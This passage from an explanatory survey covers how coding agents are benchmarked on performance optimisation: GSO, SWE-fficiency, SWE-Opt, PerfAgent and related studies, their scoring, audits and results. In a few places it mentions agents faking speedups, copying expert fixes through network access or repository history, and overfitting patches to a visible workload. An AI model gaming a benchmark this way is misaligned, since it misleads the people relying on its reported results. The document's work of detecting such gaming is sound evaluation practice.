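| GPT-5 | 0.157× | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148× | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102× | 14% | 3% | 36% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more than half of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 43%, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher. The score is a harmonic mean, which very bad results lower sharply, and Claude Opus 4.5 evidently had fewer of them. Ranking the two models by how often they match the expert would put GPT-5.2 first.

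Changing the scoring rule can also change scores when the patches stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.041× in the first version to 0.116× in the later one, probably because of the floor of 0.001. The shares of its patches that failed, sped up the code or beat the expert were identical in both versions.

### Adding memory and varied inputs

The three benchmarks from 2025 measure only time, and SWE-fficiency uses only one workload per task. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is meant to fix both problems. It came out in June 2026 and was revised in November. An earlier version was called SWE-Pro, not to be confused with SWE-Bench Pro, a separate benchmark that tests correctness.

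SWE-Opt has 102 tasks from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray, a library for labelled arrays. Each task comes from a pull request that the project's maintainers labelled as performance work and listed in the changelog. The median change is about 40 lines, and all source edits are in Python.

Each task has between 2 and 24 workloads that vary the size or type of the input. One scikit-learn task trains a classifier, a model that sorts data into categories, on 12 combinations of 50,000 or 100,000 examples, 50 or 100 features per example, and 5, 10 or 20 categories. The expert's change helps more as the number of categories grows, so testing only one small workload could miss most of the benefit.

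For each combination, Sarıkayak and colleagues record the running time, peak memory and average memory. Peak and average memory can differ a lot, because a program might need much memory for only a moment. The researchers repeat each measurement until its margin of error is small, or until they reach a limit of 12 rounds or 30 seconds. They ignore any change too small to distinguish from noise.

They first tested six models on a single answer each, without letting them run anything. Even when the models received the files that the expert had edited, only 2% to 13% of their patches changed the running time measurably. Three models then worked as agents in OpenCode, another open-source agent program, with up to 50 turns per task:

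| | Passes correctness tests | Measurable change in running time | Measurable change in peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.3% | 14.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 94.1% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Expert's patch | – | 93.1% | 70.6% |

These percentages include patches that measurably slowed the code, so they are not quite success rates. In the single-answer test, 3.9% of GPT-5.2's patches measurably changed running time, and on average they made the code slower (0.69×).

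Claude Sonnet 4.6's agent averaged a 25× speedup on the tasks where it had a measurable effect, more than the experts' 15.5×. A few extreme cases produced the 25× average, so it is hard to interpret. In one, an xarray task, the patch the model wrote in a single answer was around 100× faster on the largest inputs and used about a sixteenth of the peak memory.

The clearest finding is that agents almost never reduced memory use, even though they were prompted to reduce it as well as improve speed. Experts reduced it in most tasks. The other benchmarks do not score memory, so an agent could use much more of it and still do well on them.

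The low figures for running time are more puzzling. On SWE-fficiency, GPT-5.2 made the code at least slightly faster in 86% of tasks, and many of those tasks come from the same libraries as SWE-Opt's. Sarıkayak and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reason about performance. The test's design probably also explains part of the gap. SWE-Opt's agents receive a written description of the slow operation but no timing script, so they must first guess which inputs to measure. They also have fewer turns than the agents on SWE-fficiency (50 against 100), and the noise filter removes small gains that SWE-fficiency would count.

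## Have the scores improved, and can they be trusted?

The best score on GSO rose from under 5% in May 2025 to 44% by July 2026. The official SWE-fficiency scores show no such trend, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower there than the model it replaced. A July 2026 audit explains much of that difference. It found that a few tasks can determine a SWE-fficiency score, and that many of the experts' speedups shrink or vanish on other machines.

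### GSO from May 2025 to July 2026

GSO, by Shetty and colleagues, is the easiest of the benchmarks to follow over time. According to Epoch AI's page on GSO, its official entries all run in OpenHands with the same prompt, so they differ mainly in the model. The scores below are Opt@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Date | Best model | Opt@1 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude 4.0 | under 5% |
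| Summer 2025 | o3 | about 12% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |

Progress was slow at first. In a summer update to GSO (2025), o3's nearest rivals, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, each solved only about 7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 later became the first model to pass 25%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 18.6%. The GSO team thought earlier models had often patched a symptom or stuck with their first idea, while these two started editing sooner, tried more alternatives and analyzed algorithmic complexity more before settling on a change.

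The figures for summer 2025 and July 2026 come from a Stanford University page that stores task-by-task results from Shetty and colleagues' official reports. The page seems to leave out tasks with no recorded result, which makes some of its percentages slightly high. It lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 42.4%, which fits 42 tasks out of 99, while the official score is 41.2%, or 42 out of 102. The entry for Claude Opus 4.7 matches 45 of the full 102 tasks, and GPT-5.5, in third place behind Claude Opus 4.6, solved 41. These are all raw scores, but the GSO leaderboard also has a hack-adjusted column, which counts faked speedups as failures.

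With only 102 tasks, a score of 41% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way. The rise from 5% to 41% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, three tasks or about three points, could easily be.

Some of the random variation in scores comes from the agents, which do not produce the same patch every time. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of small, heavily used numerical routines, the speedups from two independent runs of the same model typically differed by a factor of about 1.8 for OSS-120B and about 4.7 for Qwen3.8-27B, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. GSO is less sensitive to such differences because a change in speed affects the score only when it moves a patch across the 95% threshold.

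The July figures predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which lead Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark published in October. Its tasks include performance optimisations, but the two models' headline scores (45.5% and 42.8%) combine these with every other kind of work. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September benchmark that gives separate scores for performance engineering, but it has only 34 tasks across five fields, and none of them extends the GSO series.

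### Later scores on SWE-fficiency

SWE-fficiency scores an agent by the harmonic mean of its speedup ratios. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225×. By the end of April 2026, its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored only 0.155×, even though it did far better on GSO.

The highest later figure is from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that released its M3 model in June 2026. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, a page that collects the company's reported results, lists 34.8, presumably meaning 0.348×. MiniMax ran the benchmark itself, using Claude Code as the agent software with one processor core and 2 GB of memory. The official entries run in OpenHands, and the benchmark's creators reported using machines with 64 virtual processors, so the apparent large improvement may partly reflect the different setup. A single task can also change this kind of score substantially.

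### Replaying the experts' patches

A benchmark score compares an agent with an expert, so it is only as reliable as the expert's measured speedup. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested the experts' speedups in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* by running the reference patches for all 740 tasks in GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency on four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same number of virtual processors and the same memory, but their Intel and AMD chips spanned several generations, which Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. Each patch ran three times on each machine, for a total of twelve runs per task.

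The researchers applied the same rule that each benchmark's creators had used to choose the tasks, and checked whether the expert's patch still met it in all twelve replays.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own rule | Each test runs at least 1.2× as fast (1.1× for tasks with few tests) | The timings support a gain of more than 5% | The time saved is more than twice the standard deviation of the new times |
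| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Produced a usable result in every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Expert's patch beat the old code in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the rule in every replay | 39 | 11 | 411 |

SWE-fficiency did well. Few tasks in any benchmark failed to run at all, and the failures had ordinary causes, such as a missing data file or a patch that used processor instructions some of the machines lacked.

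SWE-Perf came out worst because the gains on its tasks were so small. On 101 of the 138 usable tasks, the median change was within five percentage points of zero, so an agent that copied the expert's patch exactly could still score nothing. Its timings were less noisy than those of GSO or SWE-fficiency. Results for the same task typically varied by 1.4 percentage points between replays, compared with 3.8 on GSO and 2.4 on SWE-fficiency.

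The rule counts 39 of GSO's 102 tasks as valid, but most of the other 63 probably still contain a real optimisation. The expert's patch was faster than the old code in every replay of 91 tasks, and the median patch cut running time by more than half. The rule applies to every test in every replay, so one test whose speedup drops from 1.25× to 1.15× on a single machine disqualifies a task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement may undercount usable tasks.

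An agent can also pass without improving the code when the expert's speedup is small. If the expert's patch makes the code only 1.05× faster, the unchanged code already reaches 1 / 1.05, or 95.2%, of the expert's speedup, which is enough to pass under GSO's 95% rule. In seven GSO tasks, the expert's patch was slower than the old code in at least one replay, so this could happen there. The effect on the leaderboard is likely to be small, because Shetty and colleagues ran the original experiments on a single type of machine and found that Opt@K barely changed on others.

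### How ten tasks can decide a ranking

The audit next examined eight models that had official scores on both GSO and SWE-fficiency by April 30, 2026. The two leaderboards ranked nine of the 28 pairs of models in opposite orders. GPT-5 was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring formulas. When Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's method, counting only the patches that matched the expert, the number of reversed pairs fell to six. When they applied SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean to the GSO results, the number rose to eleven. The benchmarks also contain different tasks, so some disagreement would remain under any formula.

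A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator of the harmonic mean, while a task at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000. The ten lowest-scoring of the 498 tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator, depending on the model.

One task in Claude Opus 4.5's results had a ratio of 0.00134 and accounted for a third of the score's denominator. If the agent had matched the expert on that task and the other 497 results had stayed the same, its score would have risen from 0.225× to about 0.339×, closing nearly all of the gap to MiniMax's reported score.

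The official score can be far from typical performance. Claude Opus 4.6 was as good as the expert on a typical task, with a median speedup ratio of 1.006, and it beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks. Its official score was still only 0.155×. The score's denominator would have been 498 if the model had matched the expert on every task, but it was about 3,200. Three tasks at the floor would be enough to account for most of the excess.

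To see how much these extreme tasks mattered, the researchers raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that even the worst result could add no more than 2 to the denominator:

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency, official | SWE-fficiency, floor of 0.5 | Median speedup ratio | Tasks faster than the expert (of 498) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155× | 0.952× | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148× | 0.944× | 1.004 | 259 |
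| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225× | 0.904× | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102× | 0.888× | 0.993 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116× | 0.767× | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106× | 0.818× | 0.919 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157× | 0.867× | 0.950 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031× | 0.613× | 0.497 | 38 |

Six of the eight models changed rank, and Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third to first, the same place it holds on GSO. The value of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the researchers present it as a test of the formula, not a replacement. But when the extreme tasks have less influence on the score, SWE-fficiency and GSO both rank Claude Opus 4.6 above 4.5.

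A ratio near zero usually means that the expert found an enormous speedup and the agent found little or none, or that the agent's patch failed a test and got the score for doing nothing. Such results are seldom disasters, and only 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's patches made the code slower than before. Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a benchmark to punish very bad results, and a company worried about rare disasters might want that. But Deng and colleagues, who test their own agent software on both benchmarks, dropped SWE-fficiency's formula because of its outliers and reported Opt@1 for both.

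Agents have more room to improve on GSO than on SWE-fficiency. A median ratio near 1 means agents roughly equal the expert on a typical SWE-fficiency task, while the best agent on GSO still fails more than half the time. One likely reason is that GSO's patches are much longer and more of them involve languages such as C.

### What ten submissions achieve together

For the last part of the audit, the researchers kept only the 450 tasks that had passed every replay, 39 from GSO and 411 from SWE-fficiency. They recorded the best result among ten public submissions for each task. Every task had at least one submission that passed the tests, and 449 had at least one that was also faster than the old code. On 384 tasks (85%), at least one submission matched or beat the expert.

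That last figure is a poor guide to what a single agent can do. If ten agents each solved a random 20% of the tasks, together they would solve about 89% of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the audit's 85% does not mean that each agent solves only about 20%. The best of the eight models in the table beat the expert on 52% of all SWE-fficiency tasks, while the ten submissions together matched or beat the expert on 86% of the valid ones.

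Choosing the best of ten also inflates the result through timing noise. A patch exactly as fast as the expert's will measure slightly slower about half the time, but if several agents write such a patch, at least one will almost certainly measure faster. The researchers could also compare every patch with the expert's, whereas someone optimising new code has no expert patch and has to pick a winner using whatever tests and timings are available, after paying for ten attempts. Chen and colleagues call their figure optimistic and don't attribute it to any one agent.

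In 65 of the 66 tasks that agents still fail, the best submission was correct and faster than the old code, but slower than the expert's version. It typically reached 85% of the expert's speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency, and fell below 50% on only nine SWE-fficiency tasks.

The researchers suspected that the agents had chosen the wrong kind of optimisation, so they had GPT-5.5 sort the agents' and experts' patches into broad categories such as algorithm or memory. In 32 of the 66 tasks, the best submission used the same category as the expert and still fell short. The best submission usually matched the expert's category when the expert had improved an algorithm (21 of 31 tasks), but usually tried something else when the expert had reduced memory work (9 of 12). The researchers conclude that agents often have the right idea but don't carry it far enough. However, the categories are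 so broad that two patches that both change the algorithm may have little else in common.

So few tasks remain unsolved that it is hard to tell whether a new system is better. A system that solved ten of them might be much better, or it might have had a lucky run. Chen and colleagues recommend stronger targets, and tasks in which agents have to start from a profile or a symptom instead of a ready-made timing script. Some newer tests set very high targets. Cognition quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, in which the agent has to replace part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with code that runs at least 5,000 times as fast.

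### Could the models have seen the answers?

The reference patches are public, and the GSO tasks have been public since May 30, 2025. Shetty and colleagues released evaluation logs and transcripts on December 23, 2025. A model trained on web data from 2026 could therefore have seen both the original fixes and other agents' attempts to reproduce them.

In 2025, the benchmark's creators were reassured by low scores that models weren't copying the expert patches, but the scores are no longer low. They also argued that a patch clearly faster than the expert's can't be a copy. This is sound for individual patches, but the published totals don't show how many patches were clearly faster. An agent that reproduced the expert's patch on every SWE-fficiency task would have a median ratio of about 1, and timing noise would make its patches appear faster about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6's results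 (a median of 1.006 and wins on 52% of tasks) fit that pattern, but they also fit an agent that is about as good as the experts. Telling the two apart would require comparing the patches themselves or counting only wins by a clear margin.

Contamination does not seem to be the main cause of the rise. Models scored under 5% in 2025, even though public code was already a large part of their training data and many of the reference patches were on GitHub. If having the answers in the training data were enough, the scores should have been high from the start.

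The other evidence comes from an experiment in which Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini a large hint. They showed the model the expert's patch, had it write plans describing the strategy and the changes needed in each file, and gave these plans to an o4-mini agent that had not seen the patch. The agent still solved only 5.7% of the tasks in one attempt. A vague memory of the fix would have helped even less. However, o4-mini is a 2025 model, and a newer model that is better at writing the code might gain far more from the same hint. A model that remembered the patch word for word would not need to work anything out.

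A direct test for contamination would compare an agent's success on changes made before and after its training cutoff. The audit did not include this test, so contamination may account for an unknown part of the gain.

Agents can also look up answers while they work. An appendix to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a study of a bug-fixing benchmark, covers agents exploiting network access and a project's saved history. On an optimisation task, an agent with internet access could install the latest version of the library and copy the expert's fix from it. MiniMax blocked such commands in a different benchmark, where the agent builds a whole project from a description, but it mentions no similar precaution in its notes on SWE-fficiency.

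### Better agent software and higher spending

Better agent software can't explain much of the rise in GSO scores, because the official entries all use OpenHands. OpenHands has probably changed somewhat since the original experiments, but the prompt is the same.

The agent software that runs a model can greatly affect its score, which matters when comparing scores from different sources. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 50.5% with a simple program that gives the model only a command line, and 54.7% with OpenAI's own Codex program. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% and 52.1%. Those tasks were bug fixes, but Cui and Ma (2026) found something similar for optimisation in *PERFOPT-Bench*. They tried seven combinations of models and agent software on 12 long tasks, and none was best throughout. Changing the software could greatly change which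 tasks the same model sped up and by how much. MiniMax's SWE-fficiency score therefore reflects the Claude Code software as well as the M3 model.

More reasoning per attempt is a more likely explanation for part of the improvement. Opt@1 limits an agent to one attempt, but not how much the model reasons during it. The Stanford page lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice, at 42% with reasoning marked "high" and at 33% with no setting marked. GPT-5.4 scored 26% at "high" and 35% at "xhigh", although that gap narrows to about six points if tasks without a recorded result count as failures.

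The official 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 matches its "high" entry. Claude Opus 4.5's 28% on the same page has no setting marked, so it may be fairer to compare it with Claude Opus 4.6's unmarked 33%. If so, more than half of the apparent jump between the two models came from extra reasoning. This is a rough estimate because the labels don't show which setting the unmarked entries used. The difference in settings also affects only the last part of the rise, since the unmarked scores alone went from about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 33% for Claude Opus 4.6.

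Giving an agent more attempts raises scores as well. In the 2025 experiments, eight attempts of up to 50 steps each solved 8.8% of GSO's tasks with o4-mini and 11.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single attempt of up to 400 steps, the same total, solved 2.0% and 5.0% respectively. The longer limit mostly went unused, because three quarters of the runs that were allowed more than 200 steps stopped before 100. Gains from more attempts levelled off after about eight.

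In a small pilot, Cui and Ma found that an agent could make further progress after stopping if a new session started from a written summary of what the first had tried. Extra spending therefore seems to help most when it goes toward a new session. The official Opt@1 scores don't include this kind of gain, so they probably understate the results available to someone willing to pay for several attempts.

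## How agents find the bottleneck and improve a fix

When an agent falls short of the expert, it has often improved the wrong part of the program, or found the right part but made only a small gain. Researchers have identified both problems by profiling agents' patches. They have also built agent software that measures each attempt and gives the agent the results so it can try again.

### Where agents go wrong

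Ma and colleagues profiled SWE-fficiency's workloads before and after each patch to see which functions the expert had made faster and which the agent had. Because speeding up one function also makes its callers look faster, they counted each saving once, at the deepest function in the call chain where it appeared. They left out patches that failed a test or slowed the program down.

More than 68% of the time that experts saved came from functions the agents had not improved. On average across five combinations of model and agent software, 43% of the experts' savings were in files where the agent had gained nothing significant, 29% were in other functions of files the agent had improved, and 28% were in functions both had improved. The agents' improvements were also higher in the call stack, on average 3.8 to 4.3 calls below the workload, compared with 4.5 to 4.9 for the experts' improvements.

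These five combinations used 2025 models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini, which scored near the bottom of the benchmark. Newer models match the expert on about half the tasks, so they probably choose the right function more often. The method can also mark down an agent that reaches the same speedup in a different way. But a second result also suggests that finding the right code to change is the harder problem. Agents did worse when the workload ran for a long time or the expert had found a large speedup, while the length of the expert's patch made little difference. Most patches in this benchmark are short, though, so it is a weak test of how agents handle long ones.

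The agents also preferred shortcuts, such as storing a result for reuse or returning early when the input has a convenient property. Experts more often reduced the time needed to handle each element, for example by moving a loop from Python into compiled code. In one pandas task, comparisons on a certain type of column were slow because pandas converted the results into generic Python objects. The expert removed the conversion, for a 20.5× speedup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a faster path for columns with no missing values, which made the workload 2.3× faster.

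A small local edit can still outperform an expert's fix. When the task was to turn a pandas column into a dictionary, GPT-5 mini first copied the column into an ordinary Python list and achieved a 1.98× speedup, compared with the expert's 1.38×. Ma and colleagues think the experts' edits are generally easier to maintain.

Agents also stopped early. They had 100 actions per task, but when they fell short of the expert they had typically used only 30 to 50. Ma and colleagues suggest that future agent software should keep an agent working when the code shows signs that a larger speedup is possible.

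### PerfAgent: a new measurement after every attempt

Deng and colleagues built software of this kind, called PerfAgent, in 2026. It runs on top of Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that gives a model a command line. The team too had seen agents miss bottlenecks and stop early, and they also found that agents run too few tests on complicated changes.

Before the agent does anything, PerfAgent runs the workload repeatedly for ten seconds under py-spy, a sampling profiler that takes 100 snapshots a second. py-spy records both Python functions and native code, which is compiled in advance from a language such as C. Libraries like NumPy do much of their work in native code. When agents profile at all, they usually pick cProfile, which comes with Python. It slows the program considerably and records only the Python functions, so it cannot show what is slow inside the native code.

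The raw snapshots would fill the agent's prompt with irrelevant detail, so PerfAgent discards those taken while the workload was preparing its data and groups the rest by function. For each function, it reports the location, the chain of calls leading to it and two shares of the running time. Self-time covers only the function's own instructions, while total time also includes the functions it calls. These figures help the agent decide whether to speed up a function or call it less often. PerfAgent also flags code from outside libraries, which the agent should leave alone. A separate language model call then condenses everything into a short summary for the agent.

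When the agent issues the command that would normally end the session, PerfAgent intercepts it, applies the patch, rebuilds the project and runs tests. If the build or a test fails, the agent gets the error message. If everything passes, PerfAgent profiles the new version, sends back the measured speedup and a new profile summary, and asks the agent for a further speedup. It times only the first run of the workload, to discourage the agent from storing a result and reusing it. The agent can submit up to five times per task, within limits of $5 and 200 steps.

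Running every test after every submission would take too long. The pandas versions in SWE-fficiency-Lite, a 100-task subset of the benchmark, have about 165,000 usable tests on average. PerfAgent uses pytest-testmon, which records the code each test runs and repeats only the tests a change could affect. For pandas, this left about 32,000 tests to run. The researchers had already run each project's tests five times in random order and dropped any that ever failed, so that the agent would not waste time on failures it had not caused.

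The tool tracks only Python code, so an agent that edits C may trigger few tests or none. On GSO's NumPy tasks it selected an average of 109 tests out of about 34,000, and on the two llama.cpp tasks it selected none. A broken C function could therefore pass every round. The benchmarks run their own tests at the end, so this does not inflate PerfAgent's scores, but a developer using the same method on a real project would need to run the full test suite before merging.

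When the rounds are over, PerfAgent hands in the fastest patch that passed, which may not be the last one.

Deng and colleagues trace these rounds on GSO's NumPy string-replacement task, with GPT-5.1 as the model. The first profile showed that NumPy spent most of the time in its general-purpose code for applying a string operation to each element. The agent's first patch added a faster route in C for simple arguments and reached a 1.40× speedup. The second skipped a conversion step in Python and reached 2.36×. Without PerfAgent, an agent might have stopped after either patch.

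The next profile showed that creating a separate Python object for every string in the array still took a lot of time, which no shortcut at that level could remove. The agent then wrote a new C function to do the whole replacement, and the speedup rose to 5.56×. Profiling that function showed that it was measuring the length of each string, and removing this step raised the speedup to 5.87×. A fifth attempt measured 5.85×, so PerfAgent submitted the fourth. The difference between the last two is too small to be meaningful, but submitting the fastest attempt keeps PerfAgent from submitting a final attempt that is much slower. The ordinary OpenHands agent stopped at the first shortcut it found.

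Across GSO, the average speedup rose from 2.5× at the first submission to 6.4× at the fifth. The number of tasks with a failed build or test fell from 53 to 5, although some of that drop may come from tasks that had run out of budget.

### What each part adds

Deng and colleagues ran PerfAgent with parts removed, using GPT-5.1 throughout, and compared it with OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex program. The score columns give hack-adjusted Opt@1.

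| Set-up | GSO: passes tests | GSO: at least 1.2× faster | GSO: hack-adjusted score | SWE-fficiency-Lite: hack-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 88.2% | 46.1% | 19.6% | 26% |
| Codex | 89.2% | 48.0% | 17.7% | 39% |
| Profiling instructions in the prompt | 96.1% | 67.6% | 16.7% | 44% |
| Loop with timings only | 91.2% | 67.6% | 29.4% | 46% |
| Loop with timings and tests | 96.1% | 47.1% | 20.6% | 46% |
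| Loop with timings and profiles | 95.1% | 70.6% | 34.4% | 57% |
| PerfAgent (timings, tests and profiles) | 96.1% | 77.5% | 39.2% | 74% |

PerfAgent doubled OpenHands' score on GSO and nearly tripled it on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Much of the gain came from telling the agent how fast its patch was and asking it to continue. But the table has no row for Mini-SWE-Agent alone, so some of the difference between OpenHands and this simplest loop may come from switching agent software.

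Adding tests without a profiler made the GSO result worse. More patches were correct, but the share that were at least 1.2× faster fell from 68% to 47%, and the score dropped by nine tasks, almost back to OpenHands' level. Deng and colleagues don't test why, but a likely reason is that failing tests led the agent to make small, safe changes, since it had a list of errors to fix and no evidence about where a larger gain might be. Tests helped when the agent also had profiles. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the profiles leading it to attempt ambitious changes and the tests catching the mistakes in them. They ran each version only once, so chance may account for part of the drop without a profiler.

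Another approach was to put profiling instructions in the prompt and let the agent decide when to profile. On GSO, 68% of the resulting patches made the code noticeably faster, compared with 46% for OpenHands, but slightly fewer matched the expert. The agent probably found a real bottleneck more often and then stopped after the first improvement, because nothing made it profile again. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, where the experts' changes are much smaller, the same instructions raised the score from 26% to 44%.

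Profiles helped most when the expert had edited a low-level language. On the 60 GSO tasks where this was the case, adding profiles to a loop that already had timings raised the score from 18.3% to 25.0%. On the 42 tasks where the expert changed only Python, the gain was one task. PerfAgent edited low-level code on 48% of all GSO tasks, compared with 31% for OpenHands, and its full score on the 60 low-level tasks was 31.7%, compared with 11.7% for OpenHands.

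PerfAgent also did better than OpenHands in a task-by-task comparison. On GSO, PerfAgent matched the expert on 27 tasks where OpenHands did not, and OpenHands matched the expert on 7 where PerfAgent did not. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the figures were 52 and 4. In three of the seven GSO losses, PerfAgent's patch did well on the script the agent had seen but not on the hidden performance tests. Repeatedly optimizing for one workload can overfit the code to it.

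### Cost, and results with a weaker model

PerfAgent costs more than a single OpenHands run, so Deng and colleagues tested whether spending the extra money on more OpenHands attempts would work as well. They ran OpenHands five times on each task and used the benchmark's hidden tests to pick the best patch, which no real user could do. On GSO, this scored 26.5% at an average of $11.01 per task, while PerfAgent scored 39.2% at $2.88. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the five attempts scored 68% at $9.91, and PerfAgent scored 74% at $4.25. That six-task difference is small for a single run, but PerfAgent cost less than half as much.

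The $5 limit also held PerfAgent back on SWE-fficiency-Lite, where the agent spent much of its budget reading files and running tests. Only 40 of the 100 tasks reached a third submission. With $10 per task, 67 did, and the score rose from 74% to 77%.

The gains were weaker with Kimi-K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. Its score rose from 3.9% to 5.9% on GSO and from 22% to 32% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. The GSO gain was only two tasks, and Deng and colleagues warn against reading much into it. The share of Kimi-K2's GSO patches that passed the tests rose from 65% to 89%, so the model made good use of test failures. The researchers say open models have trouble identifying what matters in a profile and then writing the corresponding optimisation.

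How much the newest models would gain from PerfAgent is unknown. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scored 44.1% on GSO with PerfAgent before faked speedups were removed. By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the same figure in ordinary OpenHands. Newer models may already do some of what PerfAgent forces an agent to do and so gain less from it, or they may be better at acting on a good profile and gain more.

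### Having the agent benchmark its own fix

Users who report slow code seldom include a timing script like those in GSO and SWE-fficiency. *PerfBench* (Garg, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sundaresan, 2025) tested agents on 81 performance bugs from 32 projects built on .NET, Microsoft's software platform. Each task consists of the project's code and the original bug report, which has a median length of 79 words. One report describes how QRCoder, a library that generates QR codes, runs out of memory and crashes. The researchers deleted each project's saved history so that the agent could not look up the real fix.

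Under OpenHands' normal instructions, the agent writes a script that reproduces the error, fixes the code and runs the script again. These steps suit bugs that produce wrong answers, but a slow program may have no error to reproduce. Garg and colleagues changed the instructions so that the agent first writes a benchmark with BenchmarkDotNet, the standard .NET timing tool, that records both time and memory use. The agent then changes the code, reruns the benchmark to confirm the improvement and runs the project's unit tests.

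They also trimmed the tool's output. One benchmark run often prints more than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), which soon leaves little room for anything else. The modified agent sees only the final table of results, or the full error if the run fails. This cut benchmark output by more than 90%.

With these two changes, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 16 of the 81 bugs (about 20%), up from 3 (about 4%), and GPT-4.1 fixed 12, up from 1. The modified agent cost less per task with Claude Sonnet 4 ($5.03, down from $7.92) but more with GPT-4.1.

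The size of the jump partly reflects how Garg and colleagues scored fixes. A fix counts as a success if it improves at least one of the benchmarks the agent wrote, makes none of them worse and passes the unit tests. The original agent was not told to write benchmarks, so some of its good fixes may have counted as failures because there were no benchmarks to measure them. The rule can also be too generous, since an agent gets full credit for speeding up something other than the reported problem. The researchers acknowledge that a poor benchmark can hide a good fix, but argue that current models can easily write benchmarks.

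### Finding the bottleneck is only part of the work

Research in this area has paid less attention to Java than to Python. The survey in *JETO-Bench* (2026), which introduces a set of Java tasks, lists mostly Python benchmarks. For *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025) collected 65 tasks from four Java projects whose users care a lot about speed, among them the messaging system Kafka and the database query engine Presto. Each task came with a benchmark that the project's developers had written to demonstrate their own improvement.

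The models in this experiment received the files containing the slow code and wrote a patch. They could correct a patch that failed to compile or broke a test, but they were not agents and could not time any code. Between 57% and 67% of the patches, depending on the model, compiled and passed the unit tests. According to Qi and colleagues' summary of the study, about a third of these patches gave no measurable gain, and the rest gave smaller gains than the human fix.

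Yi and colleagues varied how much information they gave the models about the problem. When the models had only the code and a request to make it faster, 59% of their plausible patches targeted something other than what the developer had fixed. Showing them the benchmark code lowered this to 43%, and giving them a short description of the problem, taken from commit messages and issue reports, lowered it to 5%.

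In one Presto task, the developer made the benchmark about 145,000× faster by letting the program cut short an expensive calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro made it about 118,000× faster when it had both the description and the benchmark. With only one of them, or neither, its speedup was 1.03×.

Agents that knew where the bottleneck was did not always fix it well. Even with a description, only about a third of the patches used the developer's approach, and 61% tackled the same bottleneck in a different way. Patches that used the developer's approach had a median speedup of 2.27×, compared with 1.11× for those that took a different approach to the same bottleneck and 1.01× for those aimed elsewhere. One researcher sorted the patches into these groups, and a second person agreed on 85% of a sample of 40. The audit of GSO and SWE-fficiency was consistent with these findings.

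The exceptions included a patch that far outperformed the developer's and one that made the program slower. In a Kafka task, the developer split a lock in two to reduce thread waiting time, for a 1.28× speedup. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the benchmark code in its prompt, found that the program did not need the lock at all in some cases, and its patch reached 8.81×. In a task from Netty, a networking library, the developer gained 1.21× by having the program reuse its most recently released objects first, because the processor still had them in its cache. DeepSeek R1 blamed coordination between threads instead and rewrote a heavily used function. Its patch passed the tests but ran at about a third of the original speed, a mistake that running the developers' benchmark once would have exposed.

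Finding the slow part is harder still when the program is spread over several machines. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) introduces 65 tasks from seven microservice systems, in which many small programs handle each request by calling one another over a network. The researchers planted performance faults of nine common kinds. The best of nine combinations of agent and model averaged 42.0 points out of 100. Many of the unsuccessful patches kept the system working correctly but did not measurably change its overall speed. The researchers' profiling experiments suggest that data from the running system can help an agent here too, although results varied between repeated runs.

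## Faked speedups and tuning to the test

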